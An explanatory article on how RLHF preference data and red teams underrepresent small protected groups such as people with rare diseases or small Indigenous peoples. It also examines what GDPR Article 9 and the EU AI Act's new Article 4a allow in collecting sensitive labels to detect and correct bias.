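# Learning the preferences of small populations that data protection keeps out of AI training

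## What are preference data, and how do small protected groups go missing from them?

Preference data are records of which of a language model's answers a person judged better, or of how highly the person rated an answer. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT use them to adjust a model after it has learned to predict text, so that its answers come closer to what people want. The raters are mostly paid workers or volunteers, and a public dataset may hold judgements from one or two thousand of them. Some small populations, such as people with a rare disease or members of a small Indigenous people, hardly appear in these data, partly because privacy law and research ethics limit who may record that someone belongs to such a group. Anyone who wants a model to serve these populations therefore has to learn what they want from it without exposing their members.

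### From judgements to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict which words come next in a very large body of text. It can then write fluently, but it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased passages (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with example answers that people have written for it to imitate. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct one. Comparing two answers is much easier, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as the reason paired comparisons have spread.

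One example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. The record consists of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such records into a change in the model. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r, a hidden score for quality, and ties the rater's choice to the difference between two rewards:

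P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, raters split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Nobody observes r, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate it. They often build it by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every reward would change none of them.

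In the tuning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so they maximise the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the old one's. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

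Direct preference optimisation achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the ideal tuned model gives each answer its probability under the earlier model multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when the reward for one answer is subtracted from the reward for another answer to the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace r in the Bradley-Terry formula with the scaled log-ratios and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

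Human judgement also shapes models in two other ways. Some developers write a list of principles and have a model compare answers against it, so the judgement is that of whoever drafts the principles. In red teaming, people try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour from a model so that the developer can fix it. A red team mostly finds the harms its members think to look for. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) describes a project that paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 harmful prompts and to report harms particular to where they live. It argues more broadly that both ratings and written principles tend to apply the values of a narrow reference group to a very wide set of users.

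### What counts as a small protected group

A small protected group is one that makes up a small share of the population and whose membership counts as sensitive personal data. Examples include people with a rare metabolic disease, asexual people, members of an Indigenous people of a few thousand, followers of a minority faith, and migrants without legal residence. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of "special categories" of data, including health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Residence status is not a separate category, but a leak can lead to deportation, so it makes sense to treat it with the same care.

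The word "protected" can mislead, because lawyers also use it for traits that anti-discrimination law covers. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) separates these protected traits from sensitive attributes, which concern privacy, and from demographic attributes, which can be any characteristic of a population, including hobbies. Genetic data, for example, are sensitive but not demographic. For a small protected group, the sensitivity of the data is what matters.

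Suppose 0.5% of adults have a certain chronic illness. The fact that a person has it is health data.

### Members whom nobody recruits

A random sample of 300 adult raters will contain, on average, 1.5 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the adult population, and there is a 22% chance (0.995^300) that it will contain none. A sample of 1,500 will contain 7.5 on average and almost always at least one. Both sizes are realistic. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people in all, with a minimum of 300 for the samples it matched to the British and American censuses. The matching covered age, ethnicity and gender, so it did not ensure that people with a given illness were represented in proportion to their numbers.

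The arithmetic also generously assumes that members are as likely as anyone else to sign up. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants needed fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer, since the task did not work on mobile devices. This excluded people who speak mainly a minority language or whose only computer is a phone. Language also limited participation in the American survey reported in *Community Comfort With Automatic Sharing of Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data*, which ran only in English and Spanish. The survey reached so few Native American and Pacific Islander respondents that the analysis suffered. Distrust probably keeps others away, particularly those whom exposure would harm, though there is little evidence of why people don't respond. Checking the finished data will not reveal the gap. *Just AI Governance and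 the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of people whom an institution never let apply for support, and whose exclusion cannot be detected by comparing error rates among current applicants.

Data protection plays a smaller part in this than one might expect. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 raters on Prolific in Canada and the United States, half of them for their lived experience of immigration, of religion, or of gender and sexuality. The screening agreed with what participants later disclosed in 97 cases. Researchers can therefore recruit by sensitive traits, at least where people are willing to declare them. But these were broad categories (49 of the 104 had migrated to the country they lived in). A researcher would have to screen about 10,400 people at random to find 52 members of the half-percent group, as many as the study recruited for their lived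 experience, and the obstacle there is the cost of screening.

### Members who take part without a label

Members can also be in the pool without a group label, which is a record that a given judgement came from a member of a given group. PRISM has unusually detailed profiles, covering age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion and country of birth, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes such detail as rare in public preference data. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets and found that 8 of 1,062 candidate records reported both the demographics and the geography of the raters. One would expect seven or eight members of the half-percent group among PRISM's participants, but its standard questions do not cover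 health, so no one can identify any who took part.

The basic method does not use the label, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains a prompt and two answers but nothing about who compared them. As Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all raters as if they shared the same preferences. Suppose that, for some question about the illness, everyone in the half-percent group prefers answer B, while 70% of other people prefer A. In a pool that mirrors the population, 69.65% of raters choose A, and the fitted difference in reward is 0.83. It would have been 0.85 if no member of the group had taken part. With τ set at 0.1, the tuning step then turns a difference of 0.83 into a roughly 4,000-fold increase in the odds of A over B, so the tuned model would hardly ever give the answer that every member wanted.

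Methods to correct for this need information about who the raters are. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take information about the rater as an extra input. Coyne argues that the right correction depends on the role raters play. If they only extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, a minority's disagreement gives no reason for a correction. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, or have some authority as its representatives, there may be grounds to weight judgements by group membership, but this is possible only for groups that are labelled in the data.

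Quality control can also remove members of small groups. One choice Coyne lists for designers is whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected answers, and a member who keeps disagreeing with the majority for good reasons can look just like a careless rater. Ordinary noise makes the two harder to tell apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person had given on similar prompts, and the median PRISM rater's scores conflicted by 15 points or more in over half of the pairs. Some of these conflicts may reflect real distinctions between the prompts. The rest largely average out with hundreds of raters, but may not with seven.

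Cost and habit explain much of why so few datasets hold labels, since every extra question takes paid time and the standard formula would ignore the answer. Data protection is a smaller part of the reason. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, researchers must collect only what their purpose requires, and a cautious team leaves out sensitive traits first. Privacy instructions can also keep personal details out of the conversations. The 3,603 raters behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to leave out anything that could identify them, so a rater with a rare illness who took this seriously might never mention it. Raters can decline to answer questions, too. Kirk and colleagues offered "Prefer not to say" throughout, as good practice recommends, and the people with most to fear from exposure have most reason to choose it.

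### Labels that someone merges or deletes

Sometimes the label exists, but someone removes it before anyone can use the data, because so few people share it. Statisticians call this small-cell suppression. The US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid forbids researchers to publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures that would let a reader work one out. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), a guide for these researchers, gives the example of a procedure that 2,690 patients had, 6 of them aged 85 or over. If the researcher hid only the 6, a reader could recover it by subtracting the other age groups from the total. The researcher must therefore hide a second count too, or merge the two oldest groups into one of 100 patients aged 80 and over. Either way, the oldest patients no longer appear as a separate group.

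Under a rule like this, the half-percent group would usually disappear. A random pool of 1,500 people has an 86% chance of containing between one and ten members of the group, and a pool of 300 almost never contains more than ten.

Such gaps persist even in very large datasets. *Twenty-Five Years of Firearm Homicides and Suicides* (Emezue and Udmuangpia, 2026) divided seven years of deaths among young Americans into 72 cells by race, Hispanic origin, sex and intent. Nineteen cells held fewer than 10 deaths, the threshold below which the statistics office hides counts to protect confidentiality. Another 11 held too few for a reliable rate. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander youth, 10 of the 12 cells were unstable. Lifting the privacy rule would have revealed the hidden counts, but they would still have been too small to be reliable.

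Clear examples from preference data are harder to find, but related research shows the same mechanism. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed specialists in language technology and masked mentions of rarely studied languages before releasing the answers, since a rare language combined with other answers could identify a respondent. Merging groups for reasons other than privacy can look the same to someone using the data. In some analyses, Kirk and colleagues put Indigenous participants and Middle Eastern or Arab participants into a single "Other" category to gain statistical power. They also released the participants' own descriptions, so later researchers can undo the merger.

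Data protection can also remove the comparison group instead of the small group. According to *Dying in Darkness*, some US health authorities remove non-Native people from the data they share with Tribal health partners. Tribal epidemiologists can then count illness among their own people but cannot tell whether it is more common than among non-Native people.

### The dilemma of the group label

Without a group label, nobody can tell whether a model serves the half-percent group well. Average satisfaction could be high even if every member is badly served, because 0.5% of ratings barely affect the average. Leaving sensitive attributes out of a system does not make it fair, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also stresses. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem for technology platforms: checking for unequal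 treatment typically requires a record of each person's group, but many platforms have no such record for race or ethnicity, and keeping one invites misuse and erodes users' trust.

Labelling the members of a small group in the data puts them at risk, and removing names protects them less than it would in a large group. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, a review of the research literature, reports that people in small communities may recognise one another in de-identified data, even when the researchers have met every legal duty. PRISM's makers replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and banned attempts at re-identification, but they warn that the risk remains. Their participants talked about abortion, religion, immigration and disputes at work, and each rating links to a profile of the person who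 gave it. That link would let a researcher study a small group's preferences. But if the profile also recorded the illness, a colleague or a relative might recognise one of the seven or eight members from that, an age, a country of birth and a few conversations, and could then read everything else that person had told the model.

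## How far do existing rater pools, datasets and red teams leave these groups out?

Rater surveys rarely ask about specific illnesses, so nobody knows how many members of the half-percent group have helped to train or test a language model. The nearest evidence comes from counts of somewhat larger groups, such as Indigenous people, Muslims and non-binary people. Most of these counts date from 2020 to 2024 and describe people who judged models that companies have since replaced, so today's teams may look different. The counts still help show how members are left out even when a developer tries to include them.

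### Contractors behind the early assistants

OpenAI researchers training a model to summarise text surveyed the people who compared its summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argues that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, and reports that its own raters were more likely to be White and American. According to Kirk and colleagues' comparison of early rater pools, 21 people answered the survey, two of whom were Indigenous.

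Two years later OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Ten respondents were Southeast Asian, and none was Indigenous or Middle Eastern. The fall from two Indigenous raters to none means little in pools this small, because a group that made up a tenth of all available contractors would be missing from a random sample of 19 about one time in seven.

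When hiring raters, OpenAI wanted people who could recognise offence against many groups but, for legal reasons, could not select them by demographic criteria. It therefore asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. It also tested how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a rough cut-off of 75% for each. A candidate who saw insults that the researchers missed would lose marks on this test. OpenAI surveyed only the people it hired, so nobody knows how often that happened.

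Google had more success with recruitment. In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), 116 US crowdworkers judged a chatbot's replies for safety. The researchers sought a representative set of voices, and 13% of the workers (about 15 people) were American Indian or Alaska Native, several times their share of the US population. Four per cent were transgender, and 1%, presumably one person, was asexual. But three workers judged each reply, so if all 116 shared the work evenly, the asexual worker saw about one reply in 39, always alongside two others.

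A second group of people held conversations with LaMDA to produce the replies. Several volunteers came to more than one session, and because Google had removed identifying details from the survey answers to protect privacy, the researchers counted them again each time. This hardly distorts the count for a large group, since its members and everyone else repeat at similar rates, but in a small group one person who attends three sessions is counted as three. Twenty paid crowdworkers also filled in a different version of the survey, which had no option for non-binary people.

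### Red teams

A red team's judgements sometimes also help train the model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the scores depended on the workers' own sense of harm.

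Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey. Two were American Indian or Alaska Native, one was Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, one was Middle Eastern or North African, and one was non-binary. Fourteen were bisexual and five were gay or lesbian.

Even these counts are a poor measure of each group's influence, because about 50 people produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for each of the others. If the prolific workers were spread evenly across groups, there would be a roughly 70% chance that neither of the two American Indian or Alaska Native respondents was among them. Nobody can check, because Anthropic collected the survey anonymously and could not link the answers to the attacks. The anonymity protected workers who had disclosed their sexuality or a disability, but it also prevents researchers from using the published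 attacks to learn what any particular group finds harmful.

Google DeepMind did make that link in a January 2024 study. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 US residents and used what they said about themselves to decide which conversations each should judge. For example, if a red teamer had tried to make the model produce hate speech about Black women, two Black women would normally judge the result. If their ratings differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, a third Black woman read both explanations and gave her own verdict.

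The researchers also gave some conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. Members judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39% (the paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%). The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the gap for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could easily be chance. Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Only 17% of the conversations went to both kinds of rater, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

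The result suggests that a team without members of a group will miss some of the harm done to it. The gap could be wider for a very small group, since few outsiders know the insults aimed at it, but Weidinger and colleagues did not test any such group. Their instructions named four ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and three genders as targets. About eight participants were American Indian or Alaska Native and one was Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, but no instruction named either group. Each conversation needed two judges, and a third if they disagreed, so one participant would have been too few. Recruitment fell short even for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

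The researchers would ideally have added sexual orientation, religion, disability and age, but each new trait multiplies the number of combinations, and every combination needs enough conversations for a reliable result. They also worried that red teamers could not keep such complicated instructions in mind.

### Two large public datasets

PRISM covers far more people than these teams did. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, but few were members of small groups. The appendix lists 8 Indigenous participants, 12 Buddhists, 14 Middle Eastern or Arab participants, 21 non-binary participants and 31 Muslims. The eight Indigenous participants may belong to eight different peoples. The true counts may be somewhat higher, because a further 86 participants are listed under "Prefer not to say" for ethnicity, partly because Kirk and colleagues put unclassifiable answers there. But 104 of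 the 1,500 filled in the survey without ever talking to a model, so they left no ratings.

Broad labels can hide who took part. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Privacy also limited recruiting, because in some countries the platform had so few active workers that balancing men and women would have put the workers' privacy at risk.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is newer and larger than PRISM. Its February 2026 version holds 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so each member of a small group who takes part provides more evidence of their preferences. The demographic tables in the dataset's paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, cover gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation.

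A random sample of 3,603 people, the size of Meta's pool, would include about 18 members of the group that makes up 0.5% of the population, or three to four in each of the five countries. Meta also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all. Balancing can bring a large minority up to its share of the population, but for a 0.5% group that share is about two people per country in these subsets.

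### When the majority chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from the census-matched American or British sample, found which of 21 models the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the population. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They measured success by a model's average rating, and separately by how often people preferred it to the other models they saw.

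Smaller panels more often picked a model that people liked less. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside it worse off. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the average person than panels of 100 drawn from everyone, but non-white people were worse off.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose three quarters of a population are white. White people give model X 70 points on average and model Y 67, while non-white people give X 55 and Y 62. The population averages are 66.25 for X and 65.75 for Y. X is slightly better on average, even though non-white people rate it 7 points lower than Y.

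A white panel favors X by 3 points on average, and a mixed panel by half a point. If chance typically shifts the measured difference between two models by about 3 points in a panel of 100, the white panel picks X about 84% of the time and the mixed panel about 57%. Letting the white panel choose instead of the mixed one gives the average person a little over 0.1 of a point more, but the average non-white person about 2 points less. The white panel more reliably picks the model a mostly white population prefers because it leaves out the people who disagree.

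A representative panel is at least a partial remedy for non-white Americans as a whole, but it does much less for the group that makes up half a percent of the population. A panel of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no members of that group. If it contains one, who rates a model 20 points lower than everyone else does, the panel's average falls by only 0.2 points. Reweighting PRISM's raters to match a census, as later work does, cannot help if none of them belong to the group.

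The experiment used ratings to choose among finished models from 2023, so it does not show how much the choice of raters matters when their judgements train a model. "Non-white" also combines groups that may want different things. Other results from PRISM suggest that they do. For example, the model Llama-7b fell seven places in the ranking when only participants from Asia were counted. This evidence is noisy, because PRISM had just 60 participants born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 gave unstable rankings.

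They also found that no single model satisfied a majority. The most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. Many people in every large group would therefore have preferred another model, but they at least leave enough ratings for a researcher to notice their preferences.

### When no answer suits the rater

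A member of a small group can be in the rater pool, and labelled as one, but be unable to show what they want because none of the available answers suits them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only choose the one they dislike least.

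To measure how often this kind of gap occurs in recent models, Meta's researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests. They selected answers that differed in values. Some were traditional or religious and others secular, and some put economic and physical security first while others stressed self-expression. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive, and these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one was security-minded 30% of the time.

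The shortage also affects training. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and answers, had a model pick whichever answer better fitted a given set of values, and tuned other models on those choices. The tuned models did little better than the originals at expressing the chosen values. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and repeated the experiment with these. Traditional answers appeared in 60% of sets and security-minded ones in 53%, and the tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judging model's choices matched human labels on only 78% to 86% of a test set drawn from PRISM, but the same model judged every version, so its errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

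This is good evidence that more raters alone will not solve the problem, at least for values that large parts of a country hold, but it is weaker evidence about small groups. The survey matched its samples to each country by age, gender, education and region, but by race only in the United States. Also, a model asked for diverse answers can draw only on what it has already learned. It may produce a religious reply to grief, but nothing that a member of a small Indigenous people would recognise as suitable, and no advice that fits life with a rare metabolic disease. The study did not test such cases.

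### Traits that the surveys leave out

Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that very few reports on red teams document who took part. The available figures cover different traits, as the table shows. The counts for LaMDA's safety raters and for STAR are estimates from published percentages.

| Source | People surveyed | Indigenous | Middle Eastern | Sexual orientation | Disability | Religion |
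|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 21 | 2 | 1 | no figures | no figures | no figures |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 19 | 0 | 0 | no figures | no figures | no figures |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | no figures |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | 116 | about 15 | 3 or 4 | yes | yes | no figures |
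| Weidinger and colleagues | 313 | about 8 | no category | no figures | yes | yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | 8 | 14 | no figures | no figures | yes |

The six surveys together reached about 35 Indigenous people, nearly half of them in the LaMDA study. This count includes American Indians and Alaska Natives but not Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whom the American surveys list separately. None of the tables lists participants' specific people or nation, so a people of a few thousand could be absent from all six surveys.

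STAR also had few Muslim participants (1.3%, or about four people) and few Hindu participants (1.0%, or about three). Another 15% chose "Other" as their religion, which might include followers of several minority faiths.

The share of people who report a disability depends heavily on how the question is posed. In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, 92% of respondents reported no disability. In STAR, only 46% reported none, probably in large part because its categories included anxiety and depression, which the earlier survey did not list. Someone with a rare metabolic disease might be counted under mobility, "Other" or no disability, depending on the survey and on how the illness affects them. The diagnosis would not appear in the tables in any of these cases.

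Migrants without legal residence are missing altogether. Under Google's safety rules for LaMDA, raters had to watch for unjust effects on people because of their immigration status, caste or religion, among other traits. The published figures on the raters cover none of these three. PRISM's recruitment tended to exclude migrants in general, because Kirk and colleagues wanted to avoid a sample full of expatriates and accepted only people whose profile on the recruitment platform gave the same country of birth and residence. Some profiles were out of date or wrong, and 179 participants lived outside the country where they were born, but the survey had no question about their legal status.

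## What does data protection law forbid, and what does it allow?

A European developer that wanted to add diagnoses to a rater survey would first need an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. The article bans processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting and storing, so the ban covers recording a rater's answer.

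A developer also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to process any personal data. The most flexible is "legitimate interest", which allows processing that an organisation needs for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that purpose. Since Article 9 does not list residence status, a developer could in principle rely on this ground alone to record that a rater has no residence permit. For data that Article 9 does list, the developer also needs one of that article's exceptions, which include neither legitimate interest nor a contract with the rater.

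The ban also covers facts that a reader could infer. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2022 that the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 then protects the name. By the same reasoning, a rater's conversation about coming out to their parents is sensitive even if the survey has no question about sexuality.

### Explicit consent and the other exceptions

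Article 9 has ten exceptions, and explicit consent fits preference data best. The rater must know what the data are for, agree to that use in a clear statement, and be free to refuse. If a developer withheld ordinary rating work from people who would not disclose their illnesses, it would struggle to show that raters had a free choice.

Raters can withdraw their consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but the developer must normally delete the records. With seven or eight members of the half-percent group in a pool of 1,500, three withdrawals would remove about 40% of the evidence on what the group wants. Even so, consent plainly allows a developer to recruit members, label their judgements and train a model on them. (Whether an organisation can consent on its members' behalf is much less clear.)

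The other exceptions are narrower. One covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but in 2024, ruling on his complaint, the Court of Justice held that this did not entitle Facebook's owner to use other data about his orientation that it had gathered elsewhere. Likewise, a patient who talks about an illness in an interview does not thereby allow companies to use other data that would reveal it.

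Another exception lets non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim process data about their own members. A minority faith's association could use it to ask members what they think of a chatbot, but could not pass identifiable answers to a developer without the members' consent. A patients' association would usually not qualify. Scientific research has an exception too, but it depends on EU or national law, so a university might be able to run a study in one country and not in another.

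### Why replacing names with codes is seldom enough

Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. The data remain personal for whoever holds the key. It is harder to say whether they are personal for a recipient who has the coded records but no key.

The Court of Justice ruled on such a case in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank for comments. It sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the agency could trace back to names. The court held that a person's opinions are personal data, so it is hard to argue that a person's ratings of chatbot answers are not personal data. But it also held that coded data need not be personal for everyone who receives them, because pseudonymisation can prevent others from identifying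 the people concerned, as the Council presidency's note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) explains.

Whether a record counts as personal data under the GDPR depends on whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and small groups make identification easier. Suppose a city has 200,000 adult residents, and 0.5% of them (1,000 people) have a certain illness. A coded record describes a 34-year-old woman with the illness who was born in a country that 5% of the residents come from. If these traits are independent and ages are spread evenly over 60 years, about 83 women in the city share her age and country of birth, and on average only 0.4 of them would have the illness. Given that the record shows one such woman exists, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that she is the only resident who matches it.

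A colleague who knew of her illness could then recognise her record. A stranger would still have 83 candidates, unless she had mentioned her employer or street in a conversation. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so the developer could make the record vaguer until nobody could identify her. But that might mean deleting the illness, which is the label the developer wanted.

### Article 4a: sensitive data for finding and correcting bias

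One of Article 9's exceptions covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added such a permission to the EU's AI Act as Article 4a, which lets AI companies process special category data "exceptionally" to detect and correct bias, without asking for consent. The *Official Journal of the European Union* published the regulation on 24 July, and Article 4a took effect three days later.

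An earlier version of the permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop systems for purposes such as hiring, lending or deciding on benefits. Article 4a extends it to deployers, the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A company that makes a general chatbot can therefore use the permission.

For these newly added companies, the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The processing must also be strictly necessary to find or correct the bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission had proposed requiring only "necessity", and the Council and Parliament raised the threshold. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities had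 also recommended a strict test, which would allow processing only where the risk from bias is serious enough.

Every user of Article 4a must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the data have state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
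- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition on other data matters a great deal for language models, because a tester can often look for bias without any personal data. To find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice about a disease, doctors can write questions from invented patients and check the answers. The developer has to explain why such a test would not be enough before it touches real patients' data. (How well invented members can stand in for real ones is a separate question.)

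### Could Article 4a cover a group's preferences?

Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it must allow some use of sensitive data to change a model. A developer might argue that training on the members' ratings corrects a model's bias toward the majority's taste, but most preferences have little to do with health, fundamental rights or unlawful discrimination. For example, if members of the half-percent group would like longer answers about their illness, a model that gives them short ones has not harmed them in any of these ways.

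Even when a fault is serious, a developer may not strictly need data about the people it affects. For example, people with certain inherited metabolic diseases can become dangerously ill if they fast, so a chatbot that recommends fasting to everyone endangers them. But doctors already know about this danger and can write the test questions themselves. Article 4a fits best where a fault is serious and members of the affected group notice it more reliably than outsiders do. Hate speech is the clearest example. The STAR study found this difference in the United States, and a European developer could make a reasonable case for relying on Article 4a to repeat the study and correct any faults it found.

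Even then, Article 4a would be a poor basis for a lasting collection of preferences. Developers like to use such data for several generations of models, but they would have to delete it once they had corrected the bias, and gather new data if the bias returned in the next model. They also could not publish labelled records, as PRISM did, unless the records were anonymous. It is less clear whether a rating platform that works on the developer's instructions counts as another party.

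Article 4a also doesn't allow a company to force anyone to answer a question. A developer that has to ask people about their illnesses anyway can ask for their consent at the same time, so the permission makes the most difference for data that a company already holds, such as chat histories that reveal who has a certain illness. Because the rest of the GDPR still applies, the company would also need a legal basis under Article 6 and would normally have to inform the people concerned.

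In the regulation's introduction, lawmakers give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut people out of a service. Learning how a group would like a chatbot to talk is very different. A court might read "correction" more broadly, but courts usually read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and Article 4a has been in force for little more than four months.

### The dispute over Article 4a

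The lawmakers base their case on the harm that undetected bias does. They argue that a permission for providers of high-risk systems alone would miss much of the problem, because the organisations using those systems can also introduce bias, and systems outside the high-risk category can be biased too. This matters especially to small groups, since average ratings hide faults that affect only them.

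The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disability organisations, agrees that companies must correct bias but opposes this way of doing it. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026), it objects that nearly any organisation that uses AI may process sensitive data to test for bias, although mainly providers of high-risk systems have to test. Article 4a indeed does not require the companies it has added to test for bias. EDF also points out that organisations will largely decide for themselves whether they need the data and how much, and that a ban on re-use achieves little if nobody checks compliance.

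EDF's concern is partly about fairness. It fears that companies will take valuable data, such as recordings of people signing or of people with atypical speech, and use them to improve their products without paying the people recorded or giving them a say. It wants disabled people to help shape the technology on fair terms.

EDF reports that Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, warned that the approach could make mass collection of sensitive data normal. The risk is real for rare traits, because a company without labels would have to examine thousands of users who do not have an illness to find a few dozen who do. The strict necessity requirement should rule out most such searches, but the company is the first to judge whether a search meets it.

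EDF also reports that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to explicitly exclude children's data. Article 4a as published has no such exclusion, so the general conditions apply to children's data too.

The same regulation weakened one of the outside checks. Under the AI Act, equality bodies could previously request documents on high-risk systems directly from companies. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, a product safety regulator. EDF acknowledges that the regulator must act without undue delay and that equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. But if regulators rarely look at the records companies keep, EDF's objection will be hard to answer.

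### The Data Omnibus

The Data Omnibus, a separate bill that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. It is not yet law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, and add an exception to Article 9 for AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the exception would apply only where the developer "does not aim to process special categories of personal data" but some remain in the material.

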